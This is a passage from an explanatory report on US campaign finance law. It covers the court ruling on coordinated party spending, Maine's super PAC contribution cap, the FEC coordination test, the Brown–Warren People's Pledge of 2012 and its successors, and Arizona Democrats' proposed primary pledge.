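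| Recipient | Limit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate, primary and general election | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| National party committee | $44,300 | $44,300 |
| Fifty state party committees | $10,000 each | $500,000 |
| One donor's cheque | | $551,300 |

The state parties usually pass their shares on to the national party, sometimes on the same day. The national party can then pay for the nominee's advertising, rent or polling, so the candidate can benefit from nearly 80 times the amount the donor could give directly.

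The decision should matter much less in the 2028 primary than in the general election. The limits it removed applied to general-election campaigns, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The DNC pledge's ban on joint fundraising agreements also closes this route until the nomination is settled.

The decision gave super PACs no new freedom to work with candidates, but it took nothing away from them either. Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that it did not address coordinated spending by outside groups, so the law still treats that spending as a contribution. A donor with $10 million to spend still cannot give most of it to a party. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract more donations but super PACs and 501(c)(4)s to remain popular, according to *NRSC v. FEC*, their briefing for the law firm Skadden.

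The majority complained about the power of super PACs, arguing that the old limits had weakened parties against outside groups. It noted that PACs raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle while parties raised $2.7 billion, but the larger figure covers PACs of every kind, so it overstates the gap between parties and super PACs. Kagan replied that if the imbalance troubled her colleagues, they could reconsider the decisions that had created super PACs. Kavanaugh's opinion instead describes super PACs as having a First Amendment right "to receive and spend unlimited money". The word "receive" immediately became important in a case from Maine.

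### Maine's challenge to *SpeechNow*

In November 2024 nearly 75 percent of Maine's voters approved a cap on contributions to super PACs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, the measure bars any person or organisation from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local races, and bars the PAC from using anything above that amount for such spending. The D.C. Circuit struck down a federal limit of the same amount in 2010.

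Supporters had local reasons for wanting the cap. One testified to the Maine Legislature about a 2022 district attorney primary in which a super PAC with a single donor spent about $300,000, four times what both candidates had raised together. But Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor whose group Equal Citizens helped write the measure, mainly wanted to start a lawsuit that could reach the Supreme Court. Two conservative PACs, Dinner Table Action and For Our Future, soon sued. They said in their complaint that every federal appeals court to consider such a limit had rejected it, The Maine Wire (2025) reported.

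Lessig's group, Equal Citizens, accepts that Maine cannot limit what a super PAC spends. It argues that *SpeechNow* was wrong to treat gifts to a super PAC as being as harmless as the super PAC's own spending. Suppose a donor tells a governor, "I will give $1 million to the super PAC that supports you if you sign my bill," and the governor agrees. The super PAC's staff know nothing of the deal and spend the money without consulting the campaign. The gift is still a bribe, even though every ad is independent. A heading in the group's reply brief says that super PAC contributions "are not 'independent'" (Equal Citizens, 2026).

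The logic is sound, and prosecutors have acted on it. In the one prominent case, they charged Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey in 2015 with doing official favours for a doctor whose gifts included $600,000 to a super PAC. The judge rejected the argument that gifts to super PACs cannot be bribes and refused to dismiss the charges. But the jury deadlocked in 2017, and the judge then acquitted Menendez on the political donation counts because the evidence did not show an agreement to trade donations for favours. The case therefore supports both sides, since a super PAC gift can in principle be a bribe, but prosecutors did not prove that this one was.

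Opponents of Maine's limits on super PAC contributions say that only money under a candidate's actual control creates a risk of corruption that the state may regulate. Their lawyer, Charles Miller, told the appeals court that a gift to an independent super PAC is "simply influence and access", according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions*. They can also point out that bribery is already a crime, but bribery laws cover gifts to candidates too, and the Supreme Court has always let Congress cap those gifts as a precaution.

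In its opening brief, Equal Citizens (2025) also argued that the First Amendment, as understood at ratification, would not have stopped legislatures or voters from limiting gifts to political committees. It further argued that Maine may prevent "dependence corruption", Lessig's term for politicians' reliance on a few funders instead of the voters. The Supreme Court would have to widen its definition of corruption to accept the dependence corruption argument, whereas the argument about bribes fits the current definition.

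In July 2025, a federal magistrate judge called Maine's law "unconstitutional on its face" and barred the state from enforcing it, according to NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs*. She also blocked a requirement that PACs disclose how much each donor contributed to an independent expenditure. The state and Equal Citizens appealed to the First Circuit in Boston, one of the few federal appeals courts that had never decided whether to follow *SpeechNow*.

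Three First Circuit judges heard the case on 29 July 2026, and two seemed interested in Maine's position. Davis (2026), in *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*, reports that Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC devoted to one candidate would not at least look corrupt. Judge Seth Aframe agreed that super PACs may receive and spend unlimited money, but wondered whether they could raise it by "going to one guy" or had to go to a thousand. If each donor gave $5,000, a super PAC would need 2,000 donors to raise $10 million.

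Neal Katyal, who argued for Equal Citizens, also stressed how much had changed since 2010. CommonWealth Beacon reports that super PAC spending grew from $86 million to $6.9 billion. The later figure must include more than independent expenditures, because the FEC counts only $4.1 billion in independent expenditures by super PACs and hybrid PACs in the 2024 cycle. The increase is enormous by either measure, but a judge who accepts *SpeechNow* would regard the additional spending as additional speech.

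The two sides disagree about Kavanaugh's sentence on super PACs. Miller told the court that it meant "Game over", and Lessig's written answer began with "Wrong" (Davis, 2026, *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine's ongoing legal*). Lessig has the stronger technical argument, because the case was about parties and the justices did not need to address gifts to super PACs. But six justices joined the opinion, and Maine would need at least two of them to win in the Supreme Court.

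NOTUS reported that observers expected the First Circuit to rule in November or December 2026, and it does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Maine wins, the decision will conflict with those of the other appeals courts, and the Supreme Court will very probably take the case. If Maine loses, the justices can decline to hear it, as they do with the vast majority of petitions.

A ruling in Boston upholding Maine's cap would not by itself affect the 2028 presidential primary, because the cap covers only state and local races. Even if the Supreme Court then overruled *SpeechNow*, a billionaire could still buy unlimited ads with their own money.

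### What an amendment or a new law would have to do

Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 states must approve a constitutional amendment. To end unlimited outside spending, the amendment would have to let government limit spending by individuals as well as corporations. An amendment that reversed only *Citizens United* would restore the ban on spending from corporate and union treasuries, but billionaires could still spend without limit because that right comes from *Buckley*. A super PAC that took money only from individuals, as SpeechNow did, would also survive. The drafters would also have to decide whether the new power covered newspapers, books and films, since all of them can be used to urge people to vote for someone.

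Congress cannot cap independent spending by ordinary law while the rulings stand. It could require 501(c)(4)s and other groups to name the original donors behind their election ads. Democrats have proposed this since 2010 in several versions of the DISCLOSE Act, but none has passed the Senate. Congress could also widen the definition of coordination so that more spending by a candidate's friends and former staff counted as a contribution.

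Hawaii has passed a law that denies corporations and other "artificial persons" the power to spend money on elections, on the theory that a state need not grant that power to the organisations it creates. Davis reports that opponents have challenged the law in court, and that Montana scheduled a vote on a similar one for November 2026. Such laws would not apply to a rich individual who buys ads on their own.

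### How the FEC decides whether an ad is independent

The constitutional protection depends on independence, which the FEC judges with a three-part test. An ad counts as a coordinated communication, and so as a contribution to the candidate, only if it meets all three parts.

The payment part requires that someone other than the candidate, the campaign or a party paid for the ad, which is true of every super PAC ad.

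The content part of the test covers ads that are close enough to an election message. An ad qualifies at any time if it urges people to vote for or against a candidate or reuses the campaign's own material. An ad that only names a presidential candidate qualifies if it runs in a state between 120 days before that state's primary and the general election. If New Hampshire votes in early February 2028, its period will begin in early October 2027. Ads that ran there in July 2027 and praised a senator's record without urging a vote would generally fall outside the test, even if the senator's staff had discussed them with the group.

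The conduct part covers an ad that a candidate requested or suggested, or that the group suggested and the candidate approved. It also covers an ad if the campaign was materially involved in decisions about it or had a substantial discussion with the group about the campaign's plans. The two sides can meet this part without speaking to each other if a consultant or former employee passes useful information about the campaign's plans to the group within 120 days.

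If a candidate holds a press conference to ask a super PAC to stop running its ads, the first two parts of the test may well apply, because the group paid for the ads and they mention the candidate. The third part does not apply, because the candidate asked for fewer ads and did so in public. When the FEC adopted the test in 2003, it explained that a request on a public web page does not count as a request to a particular group, but an email to a chosen set of recipients does. Redboxing relies on the same rule.

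A candidate who publicly denounces a super PAC's ads and asks it to stop can make the group's legal position slightly safer. If the group stops, there are no further ads for the FEC to treat as contributions, and if it continues, its refusal is good evidence that the candidate does not control it. The candidate would take a greater risk by calling the group's director to explain which ads were unhelpful, since the director might use the advice in the next one. The DNC's standard public statement avoids that problem.

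### Canvassing that campaigns may coordinate

The test applies to what the FEC calls public communications, a category that includes television, radio, newspapers, billboards, paid online ads, large mailings and telephone banks. In March 2024 the Texas Majority PAC, a group that supports Democrats in Texas, asked whether it could consult federal candidates about door-to-door canvassing. The FEC said it could, because neither canvassers' doorstep conversations nor the leaflets they hand out are public communications. The group could therefore work with a campaign on the scripts and leaflets without the cost counting as a contribution.

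Other groups can rely on an FEC advisory opinion if their plans match the requester's in every important respect. Democrats requested this one, but Trump's campaign made the most conspicuous use of it later that year, through Musk's America PAC.

Canvassing is the one large expense on which a candidate can guide a super PAC and stay silent about the spending, because the FEC allows the coordination and the DNC pledge exempts canvassing. The pledge also exempts robocalls, but the FEC did not free campaigns to coordinate those. More than 500 similar calls within 30 days count as a telephone bank, which is a public communication, so a super PAC has to plan its robocalls without the campaign.

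### What a candidate can do about an unwanted ad

A candidate who sincerely wants an ad to stop has a few legal tools, and each was designed for a narrower problem.

A candidate's first option against an outside ad is to sue for defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official, and later any public figure, has had to prove that the speaker made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring the risk that it was. Most attack ads consist almost entirely of opinion and unfair emphasis, which don't meet that standard. A favourable ad usually gives the candidate no grounds to sue, even if the candidate dislikes the sponsor, because it does not harm the candidate's reputation.

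Even a strong legal claim against an ad comes too late to affect the vote, because courts almost never order a speaker to withdraw a political ad before trial. Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in Alabama's 2017 Senate election, sued over an attack ad funded by Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC. A jury awarded him $8.2 million in August 2022, nearly five years after he lost, and the super PAC appealed.

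Asking television stations not to run an outside group's ad can work within days, because stations may refuse such ads. Federal law requires broadcasters to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime and forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads. Because stations cannot censor these ads, they are not liable if one is defamatory. None of these rules applies to ads from outside groups. The Supreme Court ruled in *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973) that broadcasters need not sell time to everyone who wants to discuss public issues, rejecting the DNC's argument that they could not flatly refuse.

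A station may reject a super PAC's ad for any reason, and it can be sued for running a defamatory one. Campaign lawyers use this risk in letters demanding that stations drop an ad. In 2020, for example, Trump's campaign sent such letters about an ad from the super PAC Priorities USA, then sued a small Wisconsin station that kept showing it.

The letters work best when the lawyer can point to a clear factual error. A station has little reason to refuse an accurate ad. It must offer candidates its lowest rates in the weeks before an election but can charge outside groups much more, so it has a financial reason to accept their ads. Each station also decides for itself, so a campaign may have to persuade dozens of them. Websites and social media platforms face even less legal risk, since federal law generally protects them from liability for what their users and advertisers say.

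Candidates also have some control over the use of their names. An unauthorised committee generally may not include a candidate's name in its own, unless the name makes clear that it opposes the candidate. The rule is meant to stop donors and voters from mistaking an outside group for the campaign. Ready for Hillary, a super PAC formed before Hillary Clinton entered the 2016 race, changed its name to Ready PAC when she declared her candidacy. A separate law prohibits raising money by fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate.

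The restriction on names does not extend far beyond a committee's official title. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit blocked the FEC from enforcing it against the titles of one super PAC's websites and social media pages, including one that supported Mike Huckabee, a Republican presidential candidate. A super PAC's ads must state that no candidate authorised them, but they may use a candidate's name and picture throughout.

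## The Massachusetts People's Pledge of 2012 and its successors

A candidate has little legal power over an outside group, but two opposing candidates can agree to penalise themselves for the group's ads. In January 2012, Scott Brown, the Republican senator for Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, made such an agreement, which they called the People's Pledge. Outside groups then bought no television ads in the race for more than nine months, although it was the most expensive Senate contest of the year.

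Massachusetts candidates had tried an earlier pact, which had no penalty. In 1996 Senator John Kerry and Governor William Weld each promised to spend no more than $6.9 million on their Senate race and to deduct outside groups' spending from that limit. *Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman 2014) reports that the pact collapsed weeks before the election, with each candidate accusing the other of breaking it. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted the 2012 pledge, so he knew the negotiations well but had reason to think highly of the result.

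### What Brown and Warren agreed

The pledge covered television, radio and online ads. If an outside group ran an ad supporting Brown or attacking Warren, Brown's campaign had to pay half the cost of the ad to a charity that Warren chose. Warren's campaign had the same duty in reverse. A campaign had to pay within three days of learning what the ads had cost, how long they would run and who had bought them.

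The People's Pledge covered more kinds of sponsor than the DNC pledge does. It applied to individuals, corporations, every kind of 501(c) organisation, super PACs, and the national and state parties. It also covered television and radio ads that never mentioned voting, if they promoted or attacked one of the candidates.

The candidates left out mail, phone calls and canvassing, and Sitaraman gives practical reasons for this. Television stations keep public records of political ad sales, so a campaign can quickly find out what a group paid. The cost of a mailing or a canvassing drive is much harder to find out. Candidates also don't want to be seen condemning volunteers who knock on their neighbours' doors.

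Brown and Warren announced the terms in two joint letters, which the political blog Blue Mass Group (2012) published. They warned outside groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help". They also asked television and radio stations to use their legal right to refuse outside groups' ads.

### What a $1 million ad would have cost

If a super PAC had spent $1 million on television ads attacking Brown, Warren's campaign would have owed $500,000 to a charity of Brown's choice. An individual could give a candidate $2,500 per election in 2012, so the payment would have used up 200 maximum donations.

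A group that wanted Warren to win therefore had to weigh the value of its ads against the $500,000 she would lose. On a simple count of dollars, the ads were still worth buying. In Sitaraman's example, a campaign has $2 million for advertising. If a group spends $1 million in support and the campaign pays the $500,000 penalty, voters see $2.5 million of ads for that candidate, $500,000 more than without the group.

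But a campaign can usually buy more with a dollar than an outside group can, because stations charge outside groups higher rates and the group has to guess at the campaign's strategy. If the group pays twice as much for the same airtime, its $1 million buys only what the campaign could have bought with $500,000, and the penalty cancels the whole benefit.

Some later pledges set the penalty at 75 or 100 percent. The higher the rate, the smaller the campaign's advantage in buying ads has to be before the group's spending becomes pointless:

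| Share of ad cost owed | Penalty for a $1 million ad | Maximum donations at $2,500 | Group spending that must be worth no more than $1 of campaign money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | 200 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $750,000 | 300 | $1.33 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 400 | $1.00 |

A higher penalty rate also makes it easier for a group to bankrupt a campaign, intentionally or not. A campaign with $2 million that faced a $3 million ad buy could pay a 50 percent penalty and have $500,000 left. At 100 percent, it would owe more than it had. Sitaraman expects a candidate in that position to break the agreement and thinks voters would probably accept the excuse.

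No court was likely to make a campaign pay before election day, so the pledge depended on embarrassment as well as money. A candidate who refused to pay would have broken a recent and very public promise. The document was only a page and a half long, so reporters could easily tell when a candidate had broken it.

### How the pledge held

Brown's campaign made both payments under the pledge. In March 2012 a small group called the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality bought online ads supporting him. Brown owed about $337, according to CBS News (2012), but promised $1,000 to the Autism Consortium, the charity Warren had chosen. His campaign then ran a radio ad taking credit for the pledge.

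Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade association, ran ads urging voters to contact Brown about tax breaks for oil companies. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge did not cover issue ads but paid $34,545 anyway. ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012) accepted the campaign's argument. Sitaraman disagrees, and the pledge's text supports him because it covers any radio ad that "promotes or supports" a named candidate.

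Brown's two payments totaled $35,545, or about 14 maximum donations. They showed that he would keep his word when the penalty was small. Neither candidate ever owed $500,000, so nobody knows whether either would have paid a penalty that large.

Larger groups stayed off the air without promising to. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had spent about $2 million attacking Brown before the pledge. Its campaign director told the *Boston Globe* that it had "no intentions of breaking the pledge" (Bierman, 2012, *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*). In August, a super PAC called Friends of Traditional Banking considered running ads against Warren. She wrote to the group about the pledge and called on Brown to ask it to stay out, and the group did stay out.

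Both candidates also had enough money to manage without these groups. Their campaigns spent $82 million together, according to the Valley Advocate, a western Massachusetts newspaper. Bierman notes that the pledge helped their fundraising, since a donor who wanted to pay for advertising could do so only through a campaign. It also suited their consultants, many of whom earned a share of the campaigns' television spending.

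### What outside groups did instead

Groups moved some of their money into activities the pledge left out. The Washington Times (2012) reported on 21 October that they had spent more than $2.3 million in two months on mail, phone banks and canvassing. The League of Conservation Voters sent 150,000 households a series of mailings about Brown's links to the oil industry. One union replaced its online ads for Warren with ads for Barack Obama, which the pledge did not cover.

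Republican strategist Karl Rove reportedly told donors in August that his group American Crossroads planned television ads in Massachusetts. Warren's campaign demanded that Brown remind Rove of the pledge. The television ads never appeared, but a related 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Crossroads GPS, paid for robocalls against Warren. Her campaign did not ask Brown to pay the pledge's penalty, since the pledge allowed robocalls. The state's Democratic chairman instead suggested that Brown and Rove had illegally coordinated the calls, citing a report that the two had met (WBUR, 2012).

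Critics saw this as evidence that the pledge had failed. A column in The Patriot Post (2013) put outside groups' total spending on the race at $6.6 million and complained that voters had received large amounts of hostile mail. Voters did receive it, but mail and robocalls were a poor substitute for television advertising. If mail had been as useful to the groups, they would not have spent millions on television before the pledge.

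### Comparing Massachusetts with other states

In 2013 the Massachusetts branch of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, published the main study of the pledge. It compared the Brown–Warren race with three competitive Senate races from the same year in which the candidates had no such agreement. The branch's summary, Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge*, and the Valley Advocate's report on the study give these figures:

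| 2012 Senate race | Outside groups' share of spending | Dark money |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 9% | $3.3 million |
| Ohio | 47% | $14.1 million |
| Virginia | 62% | $19.8 million |
| Wisconsin | 64% | $13.6 million |

Common Cause also found that 36 percent of television ads in Massachusetts were negative, compared with an average of 84 percent in the other three states. Small donors gave Brown and Warren $23.5 million, about three times what outside groups spent. In the other states, outside groups spent more than five times what small donors gave the candidates.

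The 9 percent figure is low partly because Brown and Warren raised so much. Outside groups spent about $8 million in Massachusetts, while the candidates spent $82 million. If the candidates had spent $20 million, the same $8 million would have been 29 percent of the total. Still, outside groups spent far less in Massachusetts than in the other three races, where they averaged $45 million per race.

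A comparison of four races cannot show how much of that gap the pledge caused. Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin were battlegrounds in the presidential election and Massachusetts was not, so national groups had more reason to advertise in those three states regardless of the pledge. Brown and Warren also chose to sign, and candidates who want to keep outside groups away may differ from other candidates in ways that affect spending. Common Cause was campaigning for more pledges when it published the study.

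The timing is better evidence. Party officials told Bierman that groups had spent about $3 million on ads against Brown and more than $1.6 million against Warren before the pledge. By August, groups had spent more than $90 million on Senate races in 16 states but had stopped buying ads in this one. It is hard to think of another reason for groups on both sides to stop advertising in a close race at the same time. The pledge almost certainly reduced outside advertising, though nobody can say how much the groups would otherwise have spent.

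The pledge's effect on the tone of the race is less clear. Bierman found in August that the candidates' ads were mostly about their own lives and plans. Roll Call's *Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From People’s Pledge* (2012) reported that there were many negative ads by late October, but the candidates were paying for them and putting their names on them.

The pledge may also have helped Warren more than Brown. She had never run for office, and news about her unsupported claim to Cherokee ancestry dominated the campaign for over a month that spring. Dave Carney, a Republican strategist, told Bierman that without the pledge, conservative groups would have "pulverized her, maybe taken her out". Warren won in November, and GBH (2013), a Boston public broadcaster, suggested that the pledge might have cost Brown his seat.

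### Later pledges and refusals

Massachusetts held another Senate election in 2013, after Kerry became secretary of state. Two Democratic congressmen, Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, signed a new People's Pledge for their primary. They kept the 50 percent penalty and extended the pledge to direct mail, though unions could still write to their own members.

The evidence on the Markey–Lynch pledge is thinner and more mixed. The Center for Public Integrity (2013), an investigative news organisation, reported that several outside groups had spent money on the primary by mid-March. The latest was NARAL Pro-Choice America, an abortion rights group, which had paid nearly $8,000 for design work and mailing lists. Its filings did not show whether the pledge covered this spending. *Amendment* (2025), a bylaw proposal in the Arizona Democratic Party, describes the pledge as largely effective, but its sponsors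 wanted to impose a similar pledge on their own candidates.

After winning the primary, Markey asked his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, to sign a pledge for the general election. Gomez, a former naval officer, replied that the only pledge he would take was to defend the Constitution (Miller, 2013, *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending*). He had eight weeks to introduce himself to voters who usually elected Democrats, and outside groups could pay for ads while he was still raising money.

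Outside groups came back, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* described a "negative ad blitz" paid for with their money. Common Cause complained in June that this money had drowned out small donors. The contrast with 2012 is more informative than the one with Ohio or Virginia because the state was the same, although the candidates were different and the campaign was much shorter.

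Later that year, five Democrats signed a pledge for the primary to fill Markey's House seat. With five candidates, it was no longer obvious who should pay the penalty for an attack ad, so they agreed that if the sponsor had endorsed a candidate, that candidate would pay. If it had endorsed nobody, the target's opponents only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours, saying that an outside group had entered the race and including a short statement from the target. Sitaraman considers the burden of this notice negligible. A group could therefore attack one candidate without costing its preferred candidate any money, as long as it avoided a formal endorsement.

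By contrast, two Democrats running for Massachusetts attorney general in 2014, Maura Healey and Warren Tolman, agreed to pay 100 percent of the cost of any outside ad that helped them, including mail, according to GBH (2014). The money would go to a fund for victims of the Boston Marathon bombing.

More often, one candidate proposed a pledge and the other refused. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) found that candidates seemed to demand pledges to embarrass their opponents about as often as to keep outside money out. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked him to sign one and he declined. According to *The People's Pledge Gimmick* (Wachob, 2015), the Brown–Warren race was still the only congressional general election in which both candidates had agreed to a People's Pledge.

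Luke Wachob's explanation for the refusals is hard to dispute, though he wrote for a group that opposes limits on political spending and also argues that pledges deprive voters of independent information about the candidates. A front-runner may offer a pledge because a long shot needs outside help, and a rich campaign may offer one to preserve its advantage. The opponent can usually see the motive, which is a reason to refuse.

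Even candidates who support a pledge can fail to agree on its terms. In the 2020 Democratic Senate primary, Markey and his challenger, Representative Joe Kennedy III, discussed a new pledge. Markey, who had signed one in 2013, now wanted to let outside groups run positive ads, and Kennedy objected. The talks failed, super PACs supporting each man bought ads, and Markey won. The case fits the Arizona proposal's general explanation that voluntary pledges lost momentum when Democrats who expected more outside help than their opponents began to refuse them.

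Some candidates have revived the pledge since then. In March 2026 Brad Lander, a former New York City comptroller, asked Representative Dan Goldman to sign one for their Democratic House primary. That pledge set the penalty at 50 percent for ads by registered PACs and 75 percent for dark-money ads, according to The American Prospect (2026).

### When a financial penalty works, and how the DNC pledge compares

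A financial penalty works best with two candidates, because it is then clear who should pay for an attack ad. Suppose a group spends $500,000 attacking one of ten candidates and the penalty is 50 percent. If each of the other nine pays the full $250,000, the poorer campaigns may have to close. If they split it equally, the strongest rival gets most of the benefit for about $28,000. Sitaraman prefers to charge each campaign the same share of its funds. If the richest has $2.5 million and pays $250,000, a campaign with $300,000 would pay $30,000.

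That formula is fairer, but Republican groups could still exploit it in a Democratic primary. They have no candidate to protect there, so they could attack one Democrat and make the other nine pay. The DNC therefore had some reason to avoid a financial penalty for attack ads. It had less reason to avoid one for ads that promote a single candidate, because it is usually clear whom those ads help, although false-flag ads are an exception. The DNC could have charged candidates for promotional ads and required only a statement about attack ads, much as the five House candidates did in 2013.

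The 2012 pledge also depended on both candidates wanting it. Brown expected liberal groups to spend heavily against him, and he needed to look independent of the national Republican Party. Warren expected Wall Street's allies to attack her before most voters knew who she was. Sitaraman thinks each may have believed the other would receive more outside help. Opposing candidates rarely share such fears, which is why so many others refused.

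The DNC pledge improves on the Massachusetts model by putting more pressure on candidates to sign. A Democrat who refuses will lose a place in the debates, while Gomez risked only bad publicity. The DNC could have used the same power to impose a financial penalty, as The Nation (2025) suggested when the party began to consider restrictions. But Brown and Warren wrote to the groups jointly and voluntarily, which gave the groups more reason to believe them than a compulsory statement would.

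The biggest difference is that the DNC pledge costs the campaign no money. Under the 2012 terms, the $12 million of ads for Candidate A in the hypothetical example would have cost the campaign $6 million, or 1,715 donations at the current maximum. Pam Wilmot, who ran Common Cause Massachusetts, told Miller in 2013 that disavowals with no financial penalty let candidates "have their cake and can eat it, too".

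Finally, a financial penalty deters an outside group only if the group cares about the penalized campaign's finances. A super PAC devoted to one candidate should care a great deal, but an industry group that wants to defeat one of ten candidates, and doesn't mind which of the others wins, has no reason to worry about penalties on the other nine.

A penalty can also fail when an outside group spends so much that the candidate can't pay it. A 50 percent penalty on Never Back Down's television ads for Ron DeSantis would have been $17 million. Brown and Warren had far more money than the groups that wanted to help them, but many presidential candidates could not pay $17 million and keep campaigning, so they would have to break the pledge or leave the race.

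## Arizona Democrats' primary pledge and a party's power over its candidates

The 2012 Massachusetts agreement needed two willing candidates, and few later races had them. In 2025 a group of Arizona Democrats proposed that their state party require a similar pledge in every Democratic primary in Arizona. Their plan included a financial penalty equal to the full cost of the outside spending, twice the Massachusetts rate. The DNC later left a financial penalty out of its own pledge.

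On 7 June 2025 the Arizona Democratic Party's state committee, which sets the party's rules, voted almost unanimously for a resolution to stop billionaires and corporations from buying primaries. Senator Bernie Sanders congratulated the party and said other states "should follow suit", according to Common Dreams' *Arizona Democratic Party Moves to Stop Billionaires From Buying Primaries*. A committee of seven then drafted the policy for a vote in September, but two members dissented, including the chair of the Rules Committee, which oversees changes to the party's bylaws.

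### What the Arizona draft required

The Arizona Democratic Party's draft pledge applied to primaries for federal, state and local office. It required candidates to publicly reject outside spending funded by large donors. If such spending helped them anyway, they had to donate an equal sum from their campaign funds to a charity the party would pick at random from a list of up to five.

A candidate owed a penalty only if outside spending exceeded $25,000 in a local race, or $50,000 in a statewide or federal one, and the money came from contributions of more than $5,000. A union's super PAC that raised all its money in contributions of $5,000 or less could spend any amount without triggering a penalty for the candidate it supported. It is unclear how the contribution rule would have applied to a group with both large and small donors. If a group spent $900,000 from small donors and $100,000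 from one rich supporter, the candidate might have owed $100,000 or the full $1 million.

The draft covered much more than the DNC pledge does. It counted spending by individuals, companies and trade associations on canvassing and events as well as advertising. The full cost of a door-to-door operation like the one Never Back Down ran for Ron DeSantis in Iowa would have counted against the candidate.

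Candidates also could not put more than $15,000 of their own money into their primary campaigns. Without that cap, a rule against rich supporters would have favored rich candidates.

A candidate who refused to sign would lose access to VAN, the database that Democratic campaigns use to find and contact voters, and would be barred from the state party's forums, events and fundraisers. These penalties would end when the candidate signed. A candidate who signed but failed to pay within 48 hours of a ruling would face public censure. The party would also text every registered Democrat who could vote in the race about the broken promise, and would advise its local precinct officials not to work with the campaign. The draft was less clear about whether this candidate would also lose access to VAN.

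Five trustees, elected by the state committee, would investigate complaints. In a race with three or more candidates, they would decide whom an attack ad was meant to help and charge only that candidate, or divide the sum if it was meant to help several. This avoided the loophole that the 2013 Massachusetts House pledge left for groups that endorsed nobody, but it required the trustees to judge a group's intentions, sometimes within days.

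### What became of the draft

The party does not appear to have adopted the policy. The draft would have become Article XVII of the bylaws, but in the Arizona Democratic Party's *ADP Bylaws* (2025), dated the day after the September meeting, Article XVII covers conduct and conflicts of interest. Amending the bylaws requires a two-thirds vote of the state committee members present.

By January 2026, supporters had greatly scaled back their proposal to a pilot in heavily Democratic districts for that year's primary, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The pilot would exclude statewide races, and candidates would owe half of what a group spent instead of all of it.

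Some Democrats had worried about "unilateral disarmament". The policy did not apply to general elections, but a candidate whom outside groups ignored in the primary might enter the autumn campaign less well known. Jeanne Lunn, who chaired a party committee, said she would love to get rid of outside money's unfair advantage but thought the pledge was the wrong way to do it. Terry Goddard, a former state attorney general who supported the policy, said some fundraisers were quietly opposing it.

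In a poll commissioned by supporters, 72 percent of Arizona Democrats backed the idea. Support fell to 65 percent when the pollsters described the penalties. The results deserve some caution because one side paid for the poll.

Raquel Terán, a former chair of the state party, had a more personal reason to support the plan. She narrowly lost a 2024 House primary to Yassamin Ansari, who had at least $1.3 million in help from cryptocurrency companies. Under the September draft, Ansari would have had to give $1.3 million to charity, unless the threat of that penalty had kept the companies out of the race.

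According to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona Democrats divided over plan to ban corporate and billionaire contributions*, the state committee was due to meet on 24 January and might vote on the pilot then. Three months later, the Arizona Democratic Party's *ADP Bylaws* (2026) still had the old Article XVII, and the article on endorsements lacked the changes that the September draft needed. The party could have launched a pilot without amending its bylaws, but there is no sign that it did.

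Kai Newkirk, the plan's main organiser, signed a People's Pledge voluntarily when he ran for the House in 2026. Catch Fire Movement's *Candidates who signed the People's Pledge* lists him with three others, including Troy Jackson, who ran for governor of Maine. Such voluntary pledges don't solve the old problem that an opponent can refuse to sign.

New Mexico's Democrats were working on a similar rule. The party in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, approved the idea in October 2025, and a state committee spent the winter drafting. The Democratic Party of New Mexico's *Resolution to Establish a People's Primary Rule* (2026) scheduled a vote by its central committee for May 2026, with the rule expected to apply from 2027. It is unclear whether the central committee approved it. The resolution's title uses the word "deter" for billionaires and corporations, where Arizona's used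 "banning", and "deter" more accurately describes what a party can do.

No state party is known to have enforced a mandatory financial penalty, so the evidence that such a penalty would deter outside groups still comes mainly from the voluntary agreement of 2012.

### Why a party may do what a legislature may not

If Arizona's legislature had passed the September draft into law, the courts would almost certainly have struck it down. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a state law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups spent heavily against them. The Court reasoned that the law burdened a group's speech because buying an ad also sent money to the candidate the group opposed. A law that took money from the candidate a group supported would burden the group's speech in much the same way. The cap on candidates'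 own money would fail too, since the Court struck down a similar federal limit in *Buckley v. Valeo*.

A party faces a different legal test because it is usually a private association. Sandler and Prasad (2026) set out this argument in *Constitutionality of State Party Actions to Induce Primary Candidates*, a memorandum for the law firm Sandler Reiff. Joe Sandler, who was the DNC's general counsel for many years, and Aditi Prasad were answering a question from Democrats who wanted state parties to promote the People's Pledge.

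The First Amendment restrains only "state action", meaning conduct by government or conduct that courts attribute to it. A private organisation's conduct can count as state action if the organisation performs a function that has traditionally belonged exclusively to the state, such as running an election. Choosing whom to endorse or whom to invite to a party event does not qualify.

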